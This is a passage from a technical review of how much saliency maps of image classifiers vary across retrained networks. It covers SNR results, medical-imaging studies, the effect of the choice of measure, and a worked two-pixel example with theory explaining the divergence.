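A better baseline uses real maps of different images. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) did this for maps of the regions people marked as useful for recognising an object. After blurring, two people's maps of the same image had an average rank correlation of 0.58, while maps of two different images had a correlation of 0.18. The equivalent baseline for an ensemble is the agreement between one member's map of an image and another member's map of a different image, and only agreement above this level is specific to the image.

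Low resolution also raises agreement. Averaging the example's pixels into two cells gives $(4.5,0)$ for both A and B, and their cosine rises from 0.8 to 1. Software that enlarges a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map to 224 by 224 pixels produces 50,176 scores from 196 values. Random top-10% sets still overlap by 10 per cent on average, but the standard deviation of the overlap is about 6 percentage points for 196 independent values, compared with 0.4 points for 50,176. A fair comparison between Grad-CAM and a pixel-level method should first reduce both to the same resolution.

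Low variation is also not evidence that a saliency method is good. A program that marked the edges in the image without using the network would give the same map for every member of the ensemble, so the deviation map would be zero everywhere and the cosine similarity between maps would be 1. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (2023) found that deliberately trivial methods could defeat an existing measure of stability.

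### Which measures to report together

A mean map should appear beside its deviation map, on the same colour scale, so readers can see where the variation exceeds the mean. Apicella and colleagues recommend that any combined map come with either a standard deviation or a measure of how often each pixel is among the top k. In the example, each of the first two pixels is in the top two for two of the three members, and each of the last two pixels is in the top two for one member.

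The corrected SNR is the most useful single measure of the overall variation, provided that the number of ensemble members is also reported. The distribution of pairwise cosines or Pearson correlations should accompany it, because separate groups of maps can produce the same SNR as general noise. Top-k overlap measures agreement on the pixels that readers will notice, but interpreting it requires its chance level of $k/d$ and a baseline from different images. SSIM is worth adding where spatial structure matters but is a poor choice as the only measure. The coefficient of variation is best limited to pixels whose mean score is clearly above zero.

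To interpret any of these numbers, readers need to know which class was explained, how signs were treated, and how the maps were scaled and at what resolution they were compared. The number of pairs can also make an average similarity look more precise than it is. An ensemble of 30 networks has 435 pairs, but each network appears in 29 of them, so the pairs are not independent. To estimate the uncertainty of the average, one should resample the networks and recompute it each time, leaving out any pairs of a network with itself.

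## How much do saliency maps change when a network is retrained?

Retraining a convolutional network usually changes its pixel-level saliency maps a great deal, even when its accuracy hardly changes. Coarse maps, such as those of Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, usually change less. Studies differ on which methods and architectures are most stable, partly because they measure stability in different ways.

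### Signal-to-noise ratios for eight kinds of map

Woerl and colleagues trained 30 networks for each of three architectures (VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101) on each of two datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and they used its images at 128 by 128 pixels. In the main experiment, the accuracy of the 30 ResNet18 networks ranged only from 87.4 to 89.1 per cent.

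The table gives the average SNR over the validation images. For the slower methods, Woerl and colleagues used fewer images, with a tenth of the validation images for Integrated Gradients and 50 images for SmoothGrad and LIME. They applied SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients, not to plain gradients.

| Saliency method | CIFAR-10: VGG19 | CIFAR-10: ResNet18 | CIFAR-10: ResNet101 | Imagenette: VGG19 | Imagenette: ResNet18 | Imagenette: ResNet101 |
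|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.612 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.627 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.816 | 1.593 | 1.373 | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.612 | 1.112 | 0.680 | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| SHAP | 0.252 | 0.365 | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
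| DeepLIFT | 0.453 | 0.628 | 0.554 | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| LIME | 0.609 | 0.772 | 0.826 | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |

Only 8 of the 48 values exceed 1, and all 8 are for Grad-CAM. For every other method, the variation between networks was larger than the mean map.

After correction for ensemble size, the SNRs for ResNet18 on Imagenette correspond to a typical cosine similarity between two networks' maps of about 0.23 for input gradients, 0.10 for SHAP and 0.84 for top-layer Grad-CAM. These conversions are rough because they start from an average over images. The lowest SNR in the table, 0.252 for SHAP, is not far above the 0.18 that 30 maps of pure noise would give.

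The SNR also differed between image classes, but Woerl and colleagues found no correlation between an image's SNR and how well the networks predicted its class. An ensemble's saliency maps can therefore be unstable even when its prediction is confident and correct.

The pictures in the paper show larger differences than the averages do. Woerl and colleagues picked pairs of networks by hand to illustrate the differences, and when they compared saliency methods they also searched for images with especially large variation. In one pair, the maps for a golf ball highlight areas with almost no overlap. Such examples show that large differences occur, but not how often. The averages in the table do not depend on this selection. The structural similarity check covered only the four images in the paper's opening illustration.

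Woerl and colleagues conclude from this variation that some of the maps must be incomplete accounts of what in the image is related to the label, but not that any of them is wrong. They leave open whether other kinds of method would do better. In a first trial, a method that searches for the most informative mask over the image seemed less sensitive to training randomness.

### Why Grad-CAM and SHAP are at opposite ends

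Part of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from its low resolution. A standard ResNet shrinks an image by a factor of 32 in each direction, so a top-layer map for a 128 by 128 image has only 4 by 4 cells. At the intermediate layer that Woerl and colleagues tested, the map has 16 by 16 cells and the SNR for ResNet18 falls from 2.363 to 1.171. The two layers also represent different features, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of resolution from that of layer depth.

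The CIFAR-10 results need even more care because a standard ResNet reduces a 32 by 32 image to a single cell at the last layer. Unless Woerl and colleagues enlarged the images first, the top-layer values for the two ResNets measure how one number varied between networks and contain no information about location.

Grad-CAM's final ReLU may also give it an advantage, because this step raises the SNR of pure noise to 0.68. If Woerl and colleagues kept the ReLU, the SNR of 0.816 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 is only slightly higher than that of noise.

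SHAP may have the opposite problem, because sampling can add variation unrelated to retraining. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separated the two sources for models trained on tabular data by changing the model's random seed while keeping the explainer's seed fixed, and then doing the reverse. The model's seed usually caused more disagreement on two small datasets, but the explainer's seed caused more on two larger ones. Woerl and colleagues treat every saliency method as deterministic, so their SHAP and LIME figures may include some sampling noise.

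### Initial weights, data order and dropout

Woerl and colleagues tested whether fixing one of the several sources of randomness in training would stabilise the maps. They trained ResNet18 networks from the same initial weights. The SNR of the networks' input gradients was 0.830, compared with 0.694 when the initial weights varied.

This is a small improvement. Variation between networks accounts for 67 per cent of the maps' average squared length at an SNR of 0.694, and 59 per cent at an SNR of 0.830. If the maps were equally strong in both ensembles, fixing the initial weights removed only about an eighth of the variance. The rest came from other random choices during training, such as the order of the images.

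Even this estimate is uncertain, because the comparison value of 0.694 is higher than the 0.555 and 0.589 that the table gives for ResNet18. The paper does not explain this difference, and the gain from fixing the initial weights is not much larger than it.

Apicella and colleagues separated the sources of variation more systematically. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the data, only in their dropout masks, or in all three. For images, they used ResNet-20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They repeated each experiment with four batch sizes (the number of images the network processes before each weight update), for a total of 3,200 image networks. They also trained small fully connected networks on three tabular datasets, which contained features of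 spoken letters, handwritten digits and simulated waveforms.

They then computed maps with input gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP, and measured the top-k overlap between pairs of networks for k from 5 to 25 per cent of the features. They compared two networks on an image only if both predicted the same class. This excluded images on which the networks disagreed, where the maps might differ most.

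On the tabular data, the overlap was generally lowest when the initial weights varied, alone or with everything else. Changing only the data order or the dropout masks generally left the maps more similar. On the image data, the effects of the sources differed much less. The pattern was similar for all four saliency methods. Apicella and colleagues plot the overlaps but do not give the values in the text or in a table, so the study shows the relative effect of each source better than the size of the variation.

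It is unclear why the sources differ less on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar visual features from different starting points, but their image and tabular experiments used different architectures as well as different data. They also suggest that chance agreement is higher in images, but this cannot be the reason, because the expected chance overlap does not depend on the number of features.

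Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, also found no dominant source of variation for image networks. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and changed one setting at a time. Their consistency score for SHAP maps, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.05 when they changed the data order, 0.06 when they changed the random seed and 0.09 when they changed the dropout rate.

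All three studies therefore suggest that fixing the initial weights is not enough to make an image classifier's saliency maps reproducible. Reproducing a map requires fixing every random choice, and Apicella and colleagues add that the software, hardware and settings for deterministic computation also matter. Reproducing a map does not make it more representative of the maps that retraining can produce.

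### Accuracy, predictions and maps are separate matters

Equally accurate networks can make different predictions, and their saliency maps can differ even when their predictions agree. Apicella and colleagues measured three quantities to see whether they rise and fall together.

The first quantity is the size of the Rashomon set, which contains the networks in a pool whose test accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Apicella and colleagues used tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. The second is ambiguity, the share of test images for which at least two networks in that set predict different classes. The third is the top-k overlap of the saliency maps.

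The image networks in each pool were almost equally accurate, averaging about 86 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 93 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, with standard deviations of at most half a percentage point. On Fashion-MNIST, nearly every network belonged to the Rashomon set even at small tolerances, and ambiguity was typically below 20 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the set grew more gradually as the tolerance increased, and ambiguity reached about 50 per cent.

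A single dissenting network is enough to make an image count as ambiguous, so an ambiguity of 50 per cent does not mean that any two networks disagree on half the images. Two networks that are each wrong on 14 per cent of images can disagree on at most 28 per cent. Adding networks to the set can raise ambiguity but never lower it, whereas the average overlap between pairs can rise or fall.

On the tabular data, changing the data order or the dropout masks generally produced the largest Rashomon sets but relatively few conflicting predictions. Changing the initial weights made accuracy vary more, so the sets were smaller, but it produced more conflicting predictions and less similar saliency maps.

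For the image networks, the overlap between maps barely changed with the tolerance, partly because the set soon includes most of the pool as the tolerance grows. But the few networks closest to the best accuracy also agreed about as well as the whole pool did, so selecting the most accurate networks is unlikely to yield networks with similar maps.

### Depth, width and training method

Woerl and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST to test which features of a network affect the variation. They built simple networks with one to four convolutional layers and between 4 and 128 filters in the first layer, with and without ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small window). For each combination, they trained 20 networks and calculated the SNR of the input gradients.

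Wider networks had higher SNRs, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of filters, while deeper networks had lower SNRs. Adding nonlinear steps caused the largest drop, and ReLU and max-pooling had similar effects. Models with a convex training problem had the highest SNRs. Convexity means that different runs cannot end in separate local minima. Even these models varied slightly, probably because training stopped before reaching the exact solution.

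In larger networks, the effect of depth depends on the saliency method. ResNet101 has noisier input gradients than ResNet18 on both datasets. But on Imagenette its top-layer Grad-CAM maps are more stable, with an SNR of 3.171 compared with 2.363 for ResNet18.

Other changes to training had smaller or less clear effects. Batch normalisation and instance normalisation, two ways to keep a network's internal values in a stable range, gave SNRs of 0.694 and 0.702. For VGG19 on Imagenette, Woerl and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of the same function, and got broadly similar results. They also trained 30 ResNet18 networks with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, because the faster training method in their main experiments might have caused the noise. They describe the resulting SNR of 0.79 as similar. It is about a third higher than the 0.589 in the table, so the training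 method may have some influence, although the variation still exceeded the mean map.

No architecture was the most stable in every comparison. ResNets had higher SNRs than VGG19 for most methods on CIFAR-10, but not on Imagenette. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma diagnosis from retinal photographs, compared maps between networks trained on five different parts of the data. Median correlations were generally between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3 and higher for ResNet50 and Xception. The training images also differed between these networks, so training randomness alone does not explain the low correlations.

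*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) found that vision transformers, like convolutional networks, can have very different explanation patterns when trained on identical data with different seeds.

### Networks trained on medical images

Medical studies are a harder test than CIFAR-10 because their datasets are often small and the relevant signs are subtle. They also show why comparing networks requires a baseline.

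In *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019) trained three-dimensional convolutional networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using maps of grey matter derived from brain scans. For each network, they searched for the smallest smooth mask that would make the network classify patients as healthy. The mask replaces the tissue beneath it with simulated healthy grey matter, so it marks the regions the network uses to detect the disease.

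Each mask was summed within 120 brain regions, and two masks were compared by the cosine similarity of their regional totals. Masks from networks that differed only in training randomness had an average similarity of 0.69. When the training patients also changed, the average was 0.65, so the choice of patients added little variation. Masks for different patients from a single network had a similarity of 0.80, and masks for repeated scans of one patient had a similarity of 0.94. Retraining the network appeared to change the mask more than switching to another patient did.

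That comparison is not quite fair, because the search for individual patients' masks constrained size and smoothness much more strongly than the search for group masks. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem, applying the group mask from one network to the inputs of another. In their checks of the method, a mask reduced its own network's probability for the correct diagnosis to less than one in a million. With the same mask, a retrained network still gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.82, so the two networks must have responded differently to the same altered regions. But an optimised mask may also depend on peculiarities of one network that have little to do with the disease, so the test may overstate how much retraining changed the evidence the network uses.

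Across five networks trained on different subsets of patients, every mask had at least one hippocampus and one parahippocampal gyrus among its five most affected regions. Both areas are known to shrink in Alzheimer's disease. The networks' balanced accuracy, which weights patients and healthy people equally, was also similar, at 86 to 90 per cent on the test set.

In the thesis *Interpretability of deep neural networks at the model level*, Martins (2021) used the same kind of baseline with far more networks, although not on medical images. Martins trained 200 small convolutional networks for each of several cartoon-face tasks, such as recognising glasses or facial hair, and 80 VGG11 networks on photographs. Martins then compared how much maps vary between networks for one image with how much they vary between images for one network. If the first spread is as large as the second, a map depends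 as much on the training run as on the image. In some settings, the comparison suggested that what the maps highlighted might not be relevant.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported even weaker agreement in *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research*, presented at the ISMRM conference on magnetic resonance imaging. They trained a small three-dimensional network ten times, each with a different random seed, on brain scans from 166 people with Alzheimer's disease and 512 healthy people. They compared six saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and a gradient-based version of SHAP. In one example, the same region had positive scores in one network's map and negative scores in another's.

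They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which statisticians use to test whether several raters agree. They treated each network as a rater and based its ratings on the rank of each location's score within a map. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 when the raters agree no better than chance. None of the six methods exceeded 0.5.

A serious problem with this experiment is that the networks appear to have barely learned the task. Their overall accuracy was 0.75, and 512 of the 678 participants (76 per cent) were healthy. If the test set had the same proportions, a program that labelled everyone healthy would have done just as well. Shi and colleagues also report much lower accuracy for patients than for healthy participants. Networks this weak may have no stable evidence for saliency maps to show, so we can learn little from these results about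 well-trained networks.

On chest X-rays, the similarity between retrained networks' maps varies widely with the saliency method. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* compared two separately trained InceptionV3 networks. On images of collapsed lungs, the structural similarity of their maps ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, a method that scores whole segments of the image. On images of pneumonia, the same two methods were lowest and highest, at 0.270 and 0.836. Two networks trained to outline the abnormality directly had a similarity of 0.976 on the collapsed-lung data, so networks can still agree on a location despite training randomness when the training data specify it.

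The study compared only two InceptionV3 networks, so it cannot show how typical these values are. They may be atypical, because on the collapsed-lung images, SmoothGrad maps from an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet121 were more similar than those from the two InceptionV3 networks. XRAI's high similarity is only partly a strength, because its maps remained fairly similar even after the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones.

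A more favourable result comes from a larger dataset. *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* trained networks 20 times on samples of 10,000 brain scans to classify people by age and gender, and reported robust estimates of each brain region's relevance. Both the larger dataset and the use of whole regions could explain the difference.

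Some other evidence suggests that more data helps. Apicella and colleagues cite 2023 work by Poiret and co-authors in which explanations became more stable as the training data increased, and Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues suspected that too few samples caused their result. But more data alone is not enough. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, about five times as many as Imagenette, yet the SNR of ResNet18's input gradients was slightly lower on CIFAR-10.

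### Retraining only the last layers

Many practical classifiers start from a large pretrained network. The developer keeps most of the weights fixed and trains only a small new part at the end of the network. This removes much of the randomness in training, but not all of it.

In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) tested how retraining affects saliency maps, using six large pretrained networks. The networks were trained to predict human judgments of how authentic computer-generated images are. For each network, they froze the convolutional layers and trained ten versions of a small final section, varying the initial weights and how the images were split into training and validation sets. They compared the ten versions' saliency maps for each image.

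In the table, IoU measures the overlap between the top 5 per cent of pixels in each map. Two random sets of that size would score about 0.03. The last column gives the correlation between the versions' predictions.

| Pretrained network | Grad-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM IoU | LIME correlation | LIME IoU | Prediction correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
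| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

These correlations are much higher than most results for fully retrained networks. This is expected, because the feature maps that Grad-CAM adds up came from the same frozen layers in every version, and only their weights could change. The correlations are therefore best read as showing how much the saliency maps vary when the features are fixed.

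Even so, the brightest areas moved. An IoU of 0.77 means that two maps share about 87 per cent of their top pixels, and at DenseNet161's IoU of 0.41 they share about 58 per cent. Two maps can therefore have a correlation of 0.99 and still differ visibly in the part that people look at.

DenseNet161's retrained versions made more similar predictions than VGG16's (0.90 compared with 0.84), but their Grad-CAM maps were much less similar, so stable predictions did not guarantee stable maps. A network could also produce stable maps without having learned the intended task. The VGG networks had some of the most consistent Grad-CAM maps, but their predictions contained almost no information about authenticity beyond what the images' general quality provided.

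Changing the architecture affected the maps much more than retraining the final section. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten Grad-CAM maps from each pretrained network and found low to moderate agreement between the averages from different networks. Averaging should have made these maps more alike by removing noise, so the limited agreement probably reflects real differences between the architectures or in what the networks learned during their original training. For a slower method that masks square patches of the image, they compared only one version of each network, and agreement was generally near zero.

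### How the measure affects the result

Some of the most extreme figures depend on an unusual definition of consistency. To compare two networks, Watson and colleagues trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to guess which of the two had produced a given map. If the guesses are right with frequency $M$, the consistency of the pair is

$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|.$$

A classifier that can only guess at random gives a consistency of 1, and one that is always right gives 0.

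On chest X-rays, DenseNet-121 networks trained to detect fluid in the lungs had a consistency of 0.33 for SHAP and 0.17 for Integrated Gradients. A consistency of 0.33 means the classifier identified the right network for about 83 per cent of the maps. For ResNet18 on MNIST, the consistency was 0. Support vector machines, whose training problem is convex, had a consistency of 0.94.

Consistency detects systematic differences between two networks' maps across a dataset, whereas the SNR, correlation and top-k overlap compare the maps of individual images. Two networks could therefore have a consistency of 0 even if their maps were identical except for a corner pixel that always scored slightly higher in one network's maps, because a classifier could in principle use that pixel to identify the network every time. Two networks could also highlight different parts of every image and have a consistency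 of 1, if the differences followed no regular pattern and the classifier could only guess.

Distances between maps can also mislead because they grow with the extent and strength of the maps, so the distance can be large for broad maps even when their pattern is stable. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) describes a study that repeatedly trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease and measured the distance between their average maps. The distance was about ten times larger for occlusion than for LRP, Guided Backpropagation and the product of gradient and input, which the review attributes to the larger area that occlusion maps cover. LRP also had the best agreement on the ten most relevant brain regions, which is better evidence in its favour than its smaller distance.

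SmoothGrad ranks differently across studies. It had a higher SNR than plain input gradients in all six of Woerl and colleagues' settings, but the lowest structural similarity of all eight methods on both datasets in the chest X-ray study. The difference in measures may not be the only reason, because the studies also used different images, architectures and numbers of networks. Even within Re Depaolini and Hasson's study, the ranking depended on the network. Grad-CAM maps were more consistent than LIME maps for five of the six networks, but less consistent for DenseNet161.

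General findings about a saliency method or a dataset can hold up after retraining even if the map of a particular image does not, because statistics that combine many maps can be much more stable than the maps themselves. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by saliency and correlates the rankings of networks trained for different purposes. For ResNet50 and InceptionV3, most of these correlations were highly stable across random seeds. *CASE* (2025) ranked saliency methods by how strongly their maps depended on the chosen class, and the ranking stayed the same when it retrained DenseNet-201 with five seeds.

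## Why can networks that make the same predictions have different saliency maps?

Two networks can make the same predictions and still have different saliency maps because real images test only part of what a network computes. A gradient map describes how the output would respond if each pixel changed separately. If the training images never contain such changes, the training data do not determine the response, which can then depend on the initial weights. Networks can also learn to rely on different features, and some saliency methods add noise.

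### Two pixels that always match

Suppose every image has two pixels with the same value $t$, and the correct output is $t$. A linear network outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, which is $(w_1+w_2)\,t$ for these images. It is right on every image whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. But its gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so each pair of weights that sums to 1 has a different map.

Gradient descent does not choose between these pairs. For the squared error $L = \tfrac12(w_1x_1+w_2x_2-t)^2$, the two derivatives are equal:

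$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (w_1+w_2-1)\,t^2.$$

Each training step therefore changes both weights by the same amount. The sum moves towards 1, while the difference $\delta = w_1 - w_2$ keeps its initial value. Training ends at

$$w_1 = \frac{1+\delta}{2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1-\delta}{2}.$$

A network that starts at $(0.9, 0.3)$ ends at $(0.8, 0.2)$, and one that starts at $(-0.5, 0.7)$ ends at $(-0.1, 1.1)$. Both are always right on images of this kind, but their maps have a cosine similarity of only 0.15 and give the first pixel opposite signs.

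Integrated Gradients has the same problem. With a black baseline, it multiplies each weight by $t$, so the scores add up to the output for both networks, as completeness requires. But the total is divided differently between the two pixels in each network. Merging the pixels into one cell would remove the disagreement, because the cell's total weight is 1 in both networks. This may be one reason coarse maps vary less.

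Each map is accurate for its own network. The maps show a real difference between the two functions, which appears only on images unlike the training data. For example, given an image with the values $(1, 0)$, the networks would output 0.8 and −0.1.

The maps differ more when there are more matching pixels. Suppose there are $d$ matching pixels and the initial weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. After training, each pixel has the value $1/d$ in the mean map, and the SNR across networks is $1/\sqrt{d-1}$. The typical cosine similarity between two networks' maps is then about $1/d$, or 0.1 for ten pixels.

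He, Tsai and Ward (2022) showed in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* that, in linear regression, the weights keep their initial values in any direction in which the training data do not vary.

### What weight decay and noise change

Weight decay adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each step now multiplies the difference between the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$. After $T$ steps it is

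$$\delta_T = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\,\delta.$$

The data keep the sum close to 1, so the weights approach $(0.5, 0.5)$ from any starting point, but they can do so slowly. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, 61 per cent of the initial difference remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7 per cent after 100,000. If the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does, more of the difference remains.

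With enough weight decay, every member of an ensemble would have nearly the same map. But this agreement would come from the penalty rather than the data, since $(0.8, 0.2)$ fits the data just as well.

Noise in the training images has a similar effect. If independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes each pixel but not the correct output, the expected squared error is

$$(w_1+w_2-1)^2\,\mathbb{E}[t^2] + \sigma^2(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

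The second term has the same form as weight decay and also favours equal weights. However, a small training set contains chance correlations between the noise and the correct output, which the network can fit. He and colleagues show that the number of training examples must grow in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$ to limit this error, so halving the noise requires four times as many examples.

They also found that gradient descent learns more slowly in directions with less variance. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are nearly but not exactly equal, so the difference between them varies little. If that difference has a hundredth of the variance of their sum, a linear network learns the weight for the difference about a hundred times more slowly than the weight for the sum. Training can therefore stop while the weight for the difference still retains much of its initial value, even though the data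 would have determined that weight if training had continued.

### From two weights to neural networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for a nonlinear network. They assumed that the training data vary in only $d-\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions and that training changes only the first layer. The parts of the first-layer weights that point in the $\ell$ unused directions then never change. If $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active for an image, the part of the input gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

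$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. If half the units are active and half the directions unused, this is 0.35, however long training lasts. Melamed and colleagues also derived an upper bound, which weight decay multiplies by the same factor $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ as in the two-pixel example. Starting from smaller weights lowers the bound too.

Real images come close to meeting the assumption about the data. An image in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, but 216 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance in the dataset. The images still vary a little in the remaining directions, so the proof does not apply exactly.

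It also does not cover convolutional networks, whose weights are more constrained because they reuse each filter at every position. A filter one pixel wide would have to give both pixels of the example the same weight, but a filter that covers both pixels could weight them differently.

*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), a benchmark on heat stress in corals, trained networks on molecular measurements of only 13 samples, which can vary in at most 12 directions around their average. It selected the measurements with the highest gradient saliency and compared the selections on a scale from 0 (no better than random) to 1 (identical). Agreement was between 0.00 and 0.06 when only the random seed changed, and between 0.13 and 0.30 when the initial weights stayed the same but the training samples changed. The initial weights thus influenced the selection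 more than the samples did.

The initial weights seem to matter less for image classifiers than in the two-pixel example. Fixing them would remove all the variation in that example, but it removed only about an eighth in Woerl and colleagues' experiment. Directions that the data never use could still account for more than an eighth, because the gradient in an unused direction of a deep network is the product of the unchanged first-layer weights and signals from later layers, and those signals depend on the order of the data. Even so, leftover initial weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

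### Same labels, almost arbitrary gradients

The two-pixel networks differ only on images that never occur. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved that gradients can differ even between classifiers that agree on the label of every possible input.

Their theorem starts with a binary classifier $H(x) = \mathrm{sign}(h(x))$ and an unrelated function $g$. The function $g$ must be continuous, piecewise differentiable and bounded from above and below. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is then another classifier $\hat H(x) = \mathrm{sign}(\hat h(x))$ with two properties:

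- $\hat H(x) = H(x)$ for every input $x$.
- $\nabla \hat h(x) = \nabla g(x)$ for every $x$ that is more than $\varepsilon/2$ away from the nearest input with the other label.

(The printed theorem has one classifier that works for every $\varepsilon$, but the classifier in the proof depends on $\varepsilon$.)

The proof constructs $\hat h$ by adding a constant to $g$ where $H$ is positive and subtracting a constant where $H$ is negative. Each constant is large enough to give the shifted function the same sign as $H$, and neither changes the gradient. To join the pieces, the proof multiplies the shifted function by $2d(x)/\varepsilon$ in a thin strip along the decision boundary, where $d(x)$ is the distance to the boundary, so that the output falls smoothly to zero from both sides.

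For example, in one dimension, let $h(x) = x$, which has a slope of 1 everywhere, and let $g(x) = \sin(10x)$. Outside the strip, the new classifier outputs $\sin(10x) + 1.1$ for positive $x$ and $\sin(10x) - 1.1$ for negative $x$. It assigns the same labels as $h$, but its slope varies between −10 and 10. If we replaced 1.1 with 11, the probability of the correct label would be above 0.9999 everywhere outside the strip, so a low training loss would not rule this classifier out.

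The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, but it does not show that training by gradient descent would find it or come close. A ReLU network also computes a piecewise linear function, so in general it can only approximate the constructed $\hat h$. The theorem covers two classes, and it allows the gradients to differ because only the predicted labels have to match. If two networks had the same output throughout a small region around an image, their gradients at that image would be equal.

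Black and colleagues therefore also measured how much gradient maps differ between networks trained with different random seeds. As a baseline, they compared one network's maps for different images. On Fashion-MNIST, the average Pearson correlation was 0.61 in both comparisons. Structural similarity was 0.25 between networks and 0.50 between images. By these measures, a map depended on the network at least as much as on the image.

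Their networks for microscope images of colorectal tissue were much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.92 between networks and 0.00 between images. These networks all started from the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet50, which probably explains part of the agreement. In practice, then, gradients can differ greatly between networks, but they don't always.

### How to tell the causes apart

Ensemble members' saliency maps can differ for three reasons: the networks may respond differently to directions in which the training data never vary, they may rely on different features, and the saliency method may add noise. These causes call for different responses. The first matters little if future images resemble the training data, but members that rely on different features may fail on different images. Noise from the saliency method gives no information about the networks.

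Noise can make repeated runs on a single network disagree. In one example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, two runs on the same credit-risk network and the same applicant shared none of their top three features. In the same study, summarising SHAP's reference data by a few cluster centres made repeated runs agree better, but the scores could be far from those computed with the full reference data.

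A deterministic saliency method can also add variation. Logit gradients depend on any function that a network adds equally to all its logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the training loss does not constrain this shared function. Subtracting the mean logit from the explained logit before computing the gradient removes the shared function's effect.

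Telling the other two causes apart requires changing the image. Suppose one member's map highlights a dog and another's highlights the grass behind it. The best test is a set of realistic images in which dogs and grass appear separately, such as dogs on sand. If the second member's probability for "dog" drops when the dog is on sand and the first member's does not, they rely on different features. If both respond alike to every realistic change but differently to unnatural pixel patterns, the maps differ along directions in which the data do not vary.

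The table shows what to expect if only one cause is present.

| Cause | Explaining the same network again | Realistic changes to the image | Unnatural changes to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplored directions | Same map | Members respond alike | Members respond differently |
| Different features | Same map | Members respond differently | Members usually respond differently |
| Noise from the saliency method | Different map | Members respond alike | Members respond alike |

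Another check, which works for input gradients and takes less computation, is to keep only the part of each map that lies along the directions in which the training images vary most, then compare the maps again. In the two-pixel example, this turns both $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(-0.1, 1.1)$ into $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the disagreement disappears. Any disagreement that remains in a real ensemble must have another source. The check is only approximate for photographs, because the directions in which an image can realistically change differ from one image to another.

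Whether networks differ only in unexplored directions or use different features also depends on which images count as realistic. If every training photograph of a dog shows grass, the dog and the grass are like the two matching pixels, and the training data cannot separate them. If one network relies on the dog and another on the grass, the difference starts to matter when someone uses them on photographs of dogs at the beach.

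### Training an ensemble to have different maps

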